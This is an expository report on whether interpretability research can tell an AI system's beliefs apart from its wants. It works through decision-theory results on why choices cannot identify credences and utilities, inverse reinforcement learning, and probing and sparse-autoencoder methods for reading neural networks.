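# Can interpretability tell what a model believes apart from what it wants?

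## Beliefs, wants and how a network is read

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a system does by examining its internal workings. Some of this research tries to identify a system's beliefs (how it takes the world to be) and its wants (what it is trying to bring about). "Wants" here covers desires, preferences and goals. Beliefs and wants are hard to tell apart by looking only at the system's behavior.

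Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, A and B, every day and never takes door A. It may believe that A is locked, or it may know that A is open and dislike what is behind it. A record of its choices, however long, fits both explanations, but they differ in how the agent would respond to a change. If it is told that A is open, it has a reason to try A if it thought the door was locked, but not if it dislikes what is behind it. If someone instead swaps the contents of the two rooms while the agent watches, it will start choosing A if it was avoiding the contents, but not if it believes A is locked.

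A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. If finding a door locked has a utility of zero, the value of trying a door is the credence that it is open times the utility of what is behind it. Suppose both agents are sure door B is open and give what is behind it a utility of 3.

| | Agent that thinks A is locked | Agent that dislikes what is behind A |
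|---|---|---|
| Credence that A is open | 0.1 | 1 |
| Utility of what is behind A | 10 | −2 |
| At the start | A is worth 1, B is worth 3: takes B | A is worth −2, B is worth 3: takes B |
| After the announcement | A is worth 10, B is worth 3: takes A | A is worth −2, B is worth 3: takes B |
| After a swap, with no announcement | A is worth 0.3, B is worth 10: takes B | A is worth 3, B is worth −2: takes A |

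An agent's belief that a door is locked also hides how much it values what lies behind it. With a credence of 0.1, any utility below 30 would have led to the same choice at the start. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) encountered the same problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, where their program infers an agent's preferences from its route past several places to eat. One of these, a noodle shop, is closed, and the agent may not know it. The route makes most sense if the agent likes noodles a good deal, provided it firmly expected the shop to be open; otherwise the route is equally plausible whatever the agent thinks of noodles. A restaurant task in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) involves a similar problem. An agent walks until it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back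 and eats Chinese food. Because the restaurant is closed, turning back is no evidence against the agent liking it. If the restaurant had been open, the same steps would not have fitted any strong ranking of the restaurants.

Psychologists run both door tests on animals. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sucrose and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then gave out one of the foods whether or not the rats acted, and the rats did less of the action that had earned it. This corresponds to the announcement because it changes what a rat can expect its action to cause. The test that corresponds to the swap let rats eat their fill of one food and then choose between the two actions. The experimenters gave no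 food during this choice, so the rats could learn nothing new from it. The rats preferred the action that had earned the other food.

A test of this kind can give a null result even when the agent has the belief or desire in question. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, hold that an animal's action should be explained by belief and desire only when experiments show that it rests on both, but they warn against reading much into a null result. Making rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how they work for a sugar solution only if they have already had the solution and the pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this would conclude that no desire was at work. The test with the agent at the doors would mislead in the same way if the agent did not trust the announcement.

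### What makes a state a belief or a want

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief says that to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, which doesn't require active reflection. Beliefs differ from wants in what philosophers call direction of fit, meaning that a belief should fit the world, while a want should make the world fit it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains this difference in terms of success. A belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the agent desires.

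The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could be identical, but if both include butter and the man bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she was writing about two ways of knowing what happens, and the example was applied to beliefs and desires only later, starting with John Searle in 1975.

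Direction of fit determines what counts as an error, but to find a belief or desire one has to look at what the state does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. On this view, a system is disposed to act in ways that would bring about what it wants if its beliefs were true. This disposition may not show in behavior. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown give the example of Portia, who wants a Porsche but never buys one because she also wants to avoid financial ruin. Similarly, an agent might want what is behind door A, know the door is open, and still stay away because of something else it wants.

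The action-based theory has well-known problems. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault may tend to serve that way because of that belief, but this doesn't show that she wants to double-fault. Some philosophers also think that merely judging something good can move a person to act without any desire. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, to attention, or to reward-based learning. For artificial systems, the action-based theory is practical because it doesn't require feelings and makes predictions that an experimenter can test.

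Beliefs and wants are tied together because we infer each from an agent's behaviour by taking the other as given. Bennett (1991) states in *How to read minds in behavior* that an animal's behaviour shows what it wants only to someone who knows what it thinks, and vice versa. Mathematical proofs make this circularity precise, and philosophers have proposed stricter standards for counting an internal state as a belief or a want.

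### Content and attitude

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the content of a state, which is what the state is about, from the attitude, which is how the system holds that content. An AI system might believe that an earthquake has occurred, have an earthquake as a goal, or merely suppose one to work out what would follow. The concept of an earthquake would be active in all three cases, so finding it active inside a network does not show which attitude the system has.

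Identifying only the active concepts can mislead us even about the content of a thought. A system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active could be representing either the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Chalmers would like a running log of whole thoughts, each with its attitude attached. In a game of chess, the log would list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. Nobody can yet produce such a log in general.

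Credence and utility are numerical degrees of belief and desire. Giving one outcome a higher utility than another means, roughly, preferring it. A credence lies between 0 and 1, so a credence of 0.25 in rain means the same for everybody, but utility has no such natural scale.

The distinction matters in practice for AI safety. To correct an agent that avoids door A, someone must know whether to inform it or change its goal, because the announcement would correct only a false belief. They could find out by staging the announcement and the swap, but with a powerful system it would be better to know before the new situation arises. Definitions of misconduct also depend on the distinction. Deception means trying to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false, so a false statement alone does not establish deception.

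In this report, "belief" and "want" name roles. The usage goes back to Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which concerns any system whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Even a thermostat qualifies in this thin sense. It represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. If it leaves a room cold, either the sensor reads too high or someone has turned the dial down, and opening the case shows which. Chalmers has also proposed the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" for language models, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*.

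None of this settles whether language models have minds. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that the models have internal representations of the world, but inconclusive evidence on whether the models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for full-blown beliefs and desires.

The functional usage is justified only if it helps predict things, and for belief it has begun to. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles called Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict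 the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. The models' stated probabilities also set the scale of the belief, and many of the prompts specify the payoffs, so the experiment does not test the harder case in which belief and want are both unknown.

### How researchers read a network

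A neural network consists of numbers, none of them labelled as a sensor or a dial. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's list, and a small sub-network transforms the result further. In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The model uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

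The lists are the model's activations, and they change with every prompt. The weights, the numbers that govern the computation, stay fixed after training. Researchers mostly read activations, usually from the residual stream. A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so we can speak of directions in that space along which some property varies, such as whether the text is in French or whether a door in the story is locked.

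A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a door in a story is locked, off a network's activations. Suppose researchers collect stories in which a door is locked and others in which it is open, record the activations at the end of each story, and adjust the probe's weights until the locked-door stories score higher. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If the weights are (1, 2, −1) and a new story produces the activation (2, 1, 1), the score is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, or 1×2 + 2×1 + (−1)×1 = 3. Another story produces (0, −1, 1) and scores 0 − 2 − 1 = −3. The logistic function converts these scores into probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05 that the door is locked.

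The best-known demonstration used the board game Othello. As Goldstein and Levinstein recount, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. They then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the activations. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding the probe weights (1, 2, −1) once to the second activation, (0, −1, 1), gives (1, 1, 0), and the score rises from −3 to 3. Arithmetic guarantees that rise, so any evidence that the model uses the information has to come from what it writes next, for instance whether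 its character starts looking for a key. Chalmers reports that changing the Othello model's activations from "black tile on e4" to "white tile on e4" led to moves that suited a white tile there.

To train a probe, someone has to supply the right answers. This is easy for the squares of a board or the truth of simple statements but much harder for goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to do it without independent information about what the goals are. The locked-door probe has a related weakness. Trained only on stories that describe doors, it might also give a high score to an order to lock one. It would then be detecting a content that the model can either believe or want, rather than a belief specifically.

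Sparse autoencoders don't need prepared answers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to copy a model's activations through a very wide middle layer in which almost every unit must stay at zero. To do this, it has to break each activation into a few recurring components, each of which corresponds to a direction in the original model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on their model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself produced the interpretations.

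One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge, to pictures of it, and to some extent to other bridges. When the researchers amplified it, Claude began to talk about the bridge obsessively. This is good evidence that the unit is related to the bridge, but it doesn't show whether amplifying it made the model believe the bridge was part of its surroundings or made it want to talk about the bridge.

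## Why choices alone cannot fix both beliefs and wants

The agents at the two doors behaved alike only until someone made an announcement or swapped the rooms, so a patient observer could have told them apart. But three mathematical results show that even if an observer knows everything an agent would choose, different combinations of beliefs and wants still fit all of those choices. Two of the results come from the theory of rational choice and apply to agents that never make mistakes, while the third comes from AI research and applies to agents that do.

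### Money that is worth more when it is dry

In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, the agent doesn't know which of several states of the world is actual, and an act specifies the outcome the agent would get in each state. The agent assigns a probability p(s) to each state s and a utility u(s, x) to each outcome x. The utility may depend on the state. For example, an umbrella is worth more when it rains. The value of an act is the sum of p(s) × u(s, x) over all the states, where x is the act's outcome in s. The agent chooses the act with the highest value.

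Probability and utility enter this sum only as a product. For any other positive probabilities q(s) that add up to 1, we can define a new utility v(s, x) = p(s) × u(s, x) / q(s). Then q(s) × v(s, x) equals p(s) × u(s, x) in every state, so every act keeps its value, and an agent with q and v makes the same choices as an agent with p and u.

Suppose an agent bets on the weather. On one description, its credence in rain is 0.5 and a dollar is worth 1 to it whether or not it rains. On another, its credence in rain is 0.8, so by the formula a dollar is worth 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 to it when it rains and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 when it is dry.

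| | Credence in rain 0.5 | Credence in rain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a dollar in rain | 1 | 0.625 |
| Utility of a dollar when dry | 1 | 2.5 |
| Value of $10 if it rains, otherwise nothing | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 |
| Value of $4 in any weather | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 | 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 |

Every other bet also has the same value under both descriptions, because each dollar contributes 0.5 whether it is paid in rain or in dry weather. The descriptions predict different choices only when something besides the bets changes. For example, the agent with the credence of 0.8 may value money less in rain because the outdoor market closes. If someone puts a roof over the market, a dollar becomes worth the same to that agent in any weather, and it will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. An agent with a credence of 0.5 that never cared about the market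 will still pay at most 50 cents.

Watching the agent learn doesn't help tell the two descriptions apart, as Karni and Schmeidler pointed out in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (1991). When an agent rules out some states, it divides the probabilities of the remaining states by their total. That total may differ between p and q, but within each description every remaining product of probability and utility is divided by the same total. The two descriptions therefore still agree about every choice, even though their credences still differ.

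Choices do not even show which states an agent thinks impossible. If it won't pay a cent for any bet on snow, it may be certain that snow won't come, or it may have no use for money when it snows. Baccelli (2021) makes this point in *Expected Utility in 3D*, and adds that within any state that matters to the agent, choices do show how it ranks the outcomes, how the differences in utility between them compare, and how averse it is to risk. They don't show how utility in one state compares with utility in another. Since inferring credences requires that comparison, Baccelli concludes that choices leave beliefs almost wholly unidentified but identify most of what decision theorists want to know about desires.

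This is consistent with a famous theorem, though the two seem to conflict. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one probability function fits them, along with a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. But the proof considers only utility functions that give an outcome the same value in every state. For the weather agent, that restriction leaves the description with a credence of 0.5. The agent's choices can't show that a dollar has the same utility to it in rain as in sunshine. Savage's conditions require it to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and the agent with a credence of 0.8 does this too, because it prefers more money to less in any weather.

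The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued that the unique probability depends on which outcomes the theorist calls constant. If a shop cashes tokens for $1.60 each when it rains and 40 cents when it is dry, a token valid only in rain is worth 0.5 × $1.60 = 80 cents to the weather agent, and one valid only in dry weather is worth 20 cents. The agent will therefore trade four dry-weather tokens for one rain token. An observer who counts in dollars sees the agent pay as much for a dollar delivered only if it rains as for a dollar delivered only if it is dry, and infers a credence of 0.5 in rain, while an observer who counts in tokens sees odds of four to one and infers 0.8. Savage's theorem gives each observer a unique answer. Baccelli quotes Seidenfeld and his co-authors as saying that state-independent utility "cannot be explicated in the language of bets".

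The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty with Savage in a letter, using the case of a man whose wife is gravely ill. Savage conceded that the problem was serious and replied, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, works through a version in which a husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that would leave her $90,000 better off if he stays paralysed and $10,000 worse off if he recovers. Her indifference implies a credence of 0.9 in his recovery if a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, but 0.75 if a dollar is worth three times as much to her once he is well enough to enjoy it with her.

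Either figure is enough to predict which policies she will buy, but Tsakas notes that predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer requires the credence she actually has. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives a case like that of door A. A government must choose between redesigning uncomfortable seat belts and informing people who think that only reckless drivers crash.

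### Exchanging probability for value

The weather example divides the world into states, about which the agent has credences, and outcomes, which it wants. States and outcomes are hard to keep apart. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, considers one of Savage's own examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how attractive the swim is depends on how likely cramp and drowning are.

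The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without this division. In it, probability and value both belong to propositions, such as "I go for a swim", and an agent prefers one proposition to another if it would rather learn that the first is true. The value V of a proposition is the average value of the ways in which it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, then

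V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved how far an agent's preferences determine P and V. Start from one pair that fits the preferences and choose four numbers a, b, c and d. The new pair

P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

fits them equally well if three conditions hold:

- ad − bc is positive, which keeps the ranking from turning upside down.
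- cV(X) + d is positive for every proposition X the agent ranks, so that every probability stays positive.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the probability of T stays at 1.

Bolker also proved that no other pairs fit. To see why these do, let W(X) = P(X)V(X). For propositions that cannot both be true, P and W both simply add up, and so does any mixture of them. The new probability is such a mixture, cW + dP, and the new value is another mixture, aW + bP, divided by the new probability. V′ therefore still obeys Jeffrey's averaging rule. As for the ranking, a little algebra gives

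V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc)(V(A) − V(B)) / [(cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d)].

Every factor on the right other than V(A) − V(B) is positive, so A and B have the same order under the new values as under the old ones.

For example, suppose G is good news, B is bad news, and exactly one of them is true. The agent gives each a probability of 0.5 and values G at +1 and B at −1. Set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The factor cV + d is then 1.5 for G and 0.5 for B, so G's probability becomes 0.75 and its value 2/3, while B's probability becomes 0.25 and its value −2. The table also includes some combinations of G and B with a fair coin toss whose outcome doesn't matter to the agent.

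| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| G, or B and the coin lands heads | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| G or B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, or G and the coin lands heads | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both value columns give the same ranking. An agent that thinks good and bad news equally likely and cares equally about both has the same preferences as one that expects good news but dreads the bad. The second agent can differ even more from the first, since with c = 0.9 its credence in G is 0.95 and its value for B is −10. In this example, any credence in G strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same preferences.

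Preferences do settle some questions about belief. The transformation multiplies the probabilities of two equally valued propositions by the same factor, so an observer can still tell which one the agent thinks is more likely. Propositions with the same value as T keep their probabilities, so the coin stays fair. The transformation is also more restrictive than the one for state-dependent utility, which allows any positive probabilities. Once the observer has chosen a zero and a unit for value, only c is undetermined.

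The probabilities are unique, however, if the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because cV + d can then stay positive everywhere only if c is 0. Broome remarks that nobody has explained in intuitive terms what makes preferences unbounded in this way. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks that agents should never have such preferences, so he expects the ambiguity to be normal.

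Savage's theory determines more than Jeffrey's because it uses more data. The agent must rank every way of attaching outcomes to states, including gambles that nobody could set up, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions while keeping its actual beliefs about what causes what. Joyce calls the way rival theories obtain unique probabilities "mostly smoke and mirrors". These theories require that, for any two events, there be two equally desirable results, one that some prospect yields if the first event happens and one that another prospect yields if the second happens. Such prospects exist only for some pairs of events.

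### Agents that make mistakes

So far the agent has always chosen the option with the highest expected value, but people and AI systems don't always do so. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about an agent whose degree of rationality is unknown. The question arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, usually assuming that the agent acts optimally apart from random errors.

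Their model has three parts. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes everything that determines how the agent acts on its wants, including all its biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function. The observer knows both the policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation would add no information.

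Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy in question. They then construct three degenerate pairs, so called because they fit any behaviour without explaining it:

- An indifferent planner always returns the observed policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
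- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for everything else.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.

Every compatible pair also has a reversed version, in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs back before it does anything else. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, but the agent wants the opposite.

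All of these apply to the agent that avoids door A because it wrongly thinks the door is locked. In the table, it has a reward of 1 for what is behind A, a reward of 0.3 for what is behind B, and a credence of 0.1 that A is open.

| Pair | Reward for A | Reward for B | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 1 | 0.3 | Multiplies the reward for A by 0.1, then takes the door with the higher number |
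| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes B whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | Takes the door with the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | −1 | Takes the door with the lower reward |
| Reversed false belief | −1 | −0.3 | Reverses both signs, then follows the false-belief rule |

Every pair leads to door B, though several look absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right pair, even though scientists often choose between theories this way and a preference for simplicity usually gets learning algorithms around theorems of this kind.

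They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Given a program for the simplest pair compatible with the policy, a few extra lines of code can run the pair's planner on its reward function to produce the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. A degenerate pair's complexity therefore exceeds that of the simplest compatible pair by at most the length of those extra lines. Reversing a pair also takes only a few lines, so a pair and its reverse have nearly the same complexity.

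The proof of these steps assumes that the programming language can express the operations briefly. This condition is necessary because someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name and every other pair has an enormously long one. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the extra code never exceeds some constant that seems "intuitively low enough".

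The size of that constant matters more than their wording suggests. A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every additional bit of program, so a pair that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. A reversed reward could therefore start at a considerable disadvantage. But the proof limits the gap in both directions and gives no reason to think the true pair is the shorter one.

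Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, arguing only informally, that the pair people would accept as a reasonable account of a human is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. Specifying it would require stating the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description would have to include that difference. It would also have to settle matters on which people disagree, since judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions. They add that centuries of work have produced no simple method for deriving a person's goals from their behaviour. If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs. Even if it is false, the proved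 results still leave the true pair with rivals of similar complexity, including one with the opposite goals.

Someone who acts on the wrong reward function can do great damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the maximum possible. In the doors example, if the assistant picks B for the agent, the true rewards may be 1 for A and −1 for B, which gives the maximum loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other method guarantees less. Observing the agent in new environments may not remove this ambiguity, though if the agent were known to act optimally, a sufficiently varied set of environments would be enough to determine its reward function.

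Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the planner's flaws, along with forgetfulness, short-sighted planning and biases such as overconfidence. This limits what their theorems show about belief and want. The theorems separate what an agent wants from everything else about it, so an observer who somehow learned the reward function would still have to find the beliefs inside the planner. The problem would remain even if false beliefs were the planner's only possible flaw. If an observer is willing to ascribe any belief, an agent that takes door B could want anything it might expect to find there.

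### What it takes to separate them again

Tsakas's method for recovering the wife's credence relies on a second uncertainty, which he calls a proxy. Suppose her husband is in a drug trial that gives half the patients the drug and half a placebo, and she doesn't know which he received. She cares a great deal about whether he recovers, but once that is settled she doesn't care which group he was in. If she bets on which group he was in, and the bet counts only if he recovers, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever side wins, so its value cancels out. The same is true of bets that count only if he stays paralysed.

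Suppose these bets reveal a credence of 0.80 that he had the drug if he recovers and 0.40 if he does not. She also knows that his overall chance of getting the drug was 0.50. If x is her credence that he will recover, then 0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50, so x = 0.25. Her credence that he had the drug and will recover is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, which leaves 0.05 for the placebo and recovery. The chance of the placebo was 0.50, so her credence that he will recover if he had the placebo is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. A placebo should make no difference to him, so this is also the credence she had before anyone mentioned a trial. Her other bets reveal products of credence and utility, and dividing these by the credence gives her utilities, up to a common scale.

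The method needs only a few more bets, but it also rests on assumptions:

- The wife must not care about the drug for its own sake, for example because of side effects.
- Some result of the proxy must leave her original belief unchanged. The placebo does so only if her husband doesn't know that he is in a trial, since expecting to get better might help him.
- Her credence that he received the drug must match the official 50%.
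- She must think that the drug makes a difference to his recovery.

Bets can test the last of these if the first holds, but they cannot test the other three. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. If the drug trial seems doubtful, one can look for another proxy, such as a gene carried by half of all men that affects recovery but nothing else.

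Other economists have used different kinds of data. Jacques Drèze considered agents that can influence which state occurs. Jay Lu uses many repeated choices that an agent makes after receiving signals, though Tsakas notes that this approach is of little use for one-off events such as the husband's illness. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* has the agent choose an action and a bet for each observation it might make. The theorist can then identify from these choices which bets are equally good for the agent whatever happens, instead of having to decide this in advance.

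Mononen uses the same kind of data but assumes the agent is unsure of its own probabilities. Suppose the weather agent's credence in rain is a range from 0.7 to 0.9, and it cautiously judges each bet by the credence in that range that makes the bet look worst. As before, a dollar is worth 0.625 to it in rain and 2.5 in dry weather. The agent uses 0.7 for bets that leave it better off in rain and 0.9 for bets that leave it better off in dry weather. It switches where a bet leaves it equally well off in both, which happens when the bet pays four times as many dollars in rain as in dry weather. An observer can find this point from the agent's choices, because the rate at which it trades rain dollars for dry dollars changes there. If the agent valued money equally in all weathers, the switch would come where the two payments are equal.

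Some algebra shows why the earlier trick fails. To keep every product unchanged, an alternative description would have to multiply the credence in rain, q, by a number r and the credence in dry weather, 1 − q, by a number t, then divide the corresponding utilities by the same numbers. The new credences must still add up to 1, so rq + t(1 − q) = 1. Many values of r and t satisfy this equation for a single q. If it has to hold for both q = 0.7 and q = 0.9, r and t must both be 1, which leaves the original credences and utilities unchanged.

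Mononen proves a general version of this for a wide family of models. With more than two states, the agent must be uncertain about the relative likelihood of every pair of states that matter to it, which he calls full-dimensional uncertainty. He describes ordinary expected utility as a "knife-edge case" in which identification happens to fail. His result assumes that the agent is uncertain about its probabilities and, when choosing, handles that uncertainty in one of the ways the models allow. The observer then recovers a range of credences. The theorem does not help with an agent that has one precise credence in each state. Baccelli thinks that state-dependent utility remains a problem, to some extent, for any attempt to define beliefs in terms of bets, even outside expected utility theory.

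Joyce's solution for Jeffrey's theory is to add a second ranking instead of trying to extract beliefs from preferences. This ranking records which of any two propositions the agent is more confident in. Joyce shows that if it obeys the standard rules of comparative probability and agrees with whatever the preferences already reveal about belief, exactly one probability function fits both rankings. In the example of good and bad news, a single comparison is enough. Suppose the agent is exactly as confident in G as in getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin. The agent doesn't care about the coin, so the probability of at least one head is 0.75 on every description. G must then also have a probability of 0.75, so c is 0.5 and the values of G and B are 2/3 and −2. An undated paper, *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, also derives a unique probability function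 from a preference ranking and a confidence ranking together.

Joyce defends the extra confidence ranking by arguing that beliefs can exist without desires. A Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still think some events unlikely and treat some facts as evidence for others. If preferences fixed all beliefs, someone with milder desires could hold fewer opinions about what is likely, which seems absurd. His theorem doesn't provide a way for an observer to find out the ranking. An observer could ask the agent, but that assumes the agent answers sincerely. For an AI system, a reading of its internal states might supply the ranking, if there were independent grounds for thinking that the reading measured belief.

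None of these three repairs is designed for an agent that makes mistakes of an unknown kind. To interpret such an agent's choices, an observer has to assume something about the mistakes, as Evans and colleagues do in their work on routes past restaurants. Their program considers agents that differ in their utilities, their initial beliefs, the amount of random noise in their choices and how steeply they discount the future. The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and the delay in days, an agent would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. Only some of the simulated agents foresee that they will change their minds in this way as a reward gets closer. The program gives each combination of these features a starting probability and uses Bayes' rule to favour those that make the observed route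 likely.

In one test, an agent went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café and had given in to temptation when it passed close to a doughnut shop. So the method can infer that an agent wants something it usually fails to choose, which is impossible for any method that equates wants with choices. This works because Evans and colleagues decided in advance which flaws the agent could have. They did not include the possibility that the agent reverses the sign of its rewards, so the method did not need evidence to rule it out.

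Evans and colleagues checked the program's conclusions by asking people to explain some of the same routes. In the experiment where the agent knew all the facts, 120 participants gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved yielding to temptation or taking a detour to avoid it, much as the program did. Armstrong and Mindermann would expect this agreement. They argue that humans can infer one another's goals because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and say people could not have learned them from any amount of observation. The agreement is evidence that the program shares some of these assumptions, but they may not hold for an agent that isn't human.

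## What access to the internals adds, and what would count as success

The theorems about choice use only an agent's behaviour as data. Researchers who study a neural network can also record every weight and activation. Two agents that would make the same choice in every situation may still compute their choices differently, and the proofs don't rule out telling them apart by examining the computation. But an observer who does this still needs a reason to call one part of the computation a belief and another a want.

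Suppose someone inspects the internals of the agent that avoids door A and finds that it stores two numbers for that door, 0.1 and 1. It multiplies them, compares the result with 0.3 for door B, and takes B. The 0.1 could be its credence that A is open and the 1 the utility of what lies behind it, or the agent could be certain that A is open and assign a utility of only 0.1 to what lies behind it. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so both readings fit the same program.

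### Interpreting Karl

In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson gave the name "radical interpretation" to working out, from scratch, what a person believes, wants and means. As Chalmers describes it, Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis gave the interpreter every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system and asked how to "solve for the rest".

Davidson's and Lewis's versions differ over whether looking inside an agent could settle what it believes. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Davidson's claim that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker believes. If he is right, two descriptions that fit all of an agent's behaviour equally well do not disagree about any further fact, so examining the agent's internals cannot show which is correct. Lewis's version allows that facts inside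 Karl could show which description is correct.

Chalmers reports that programmes based on behaviour alone have gradually lost favour, and he adds a version for AI in which the interpreter starts from a system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis did not think anyone could carry out his task on a real Karl, since nobody has the facts about Karl's brain, but researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network.

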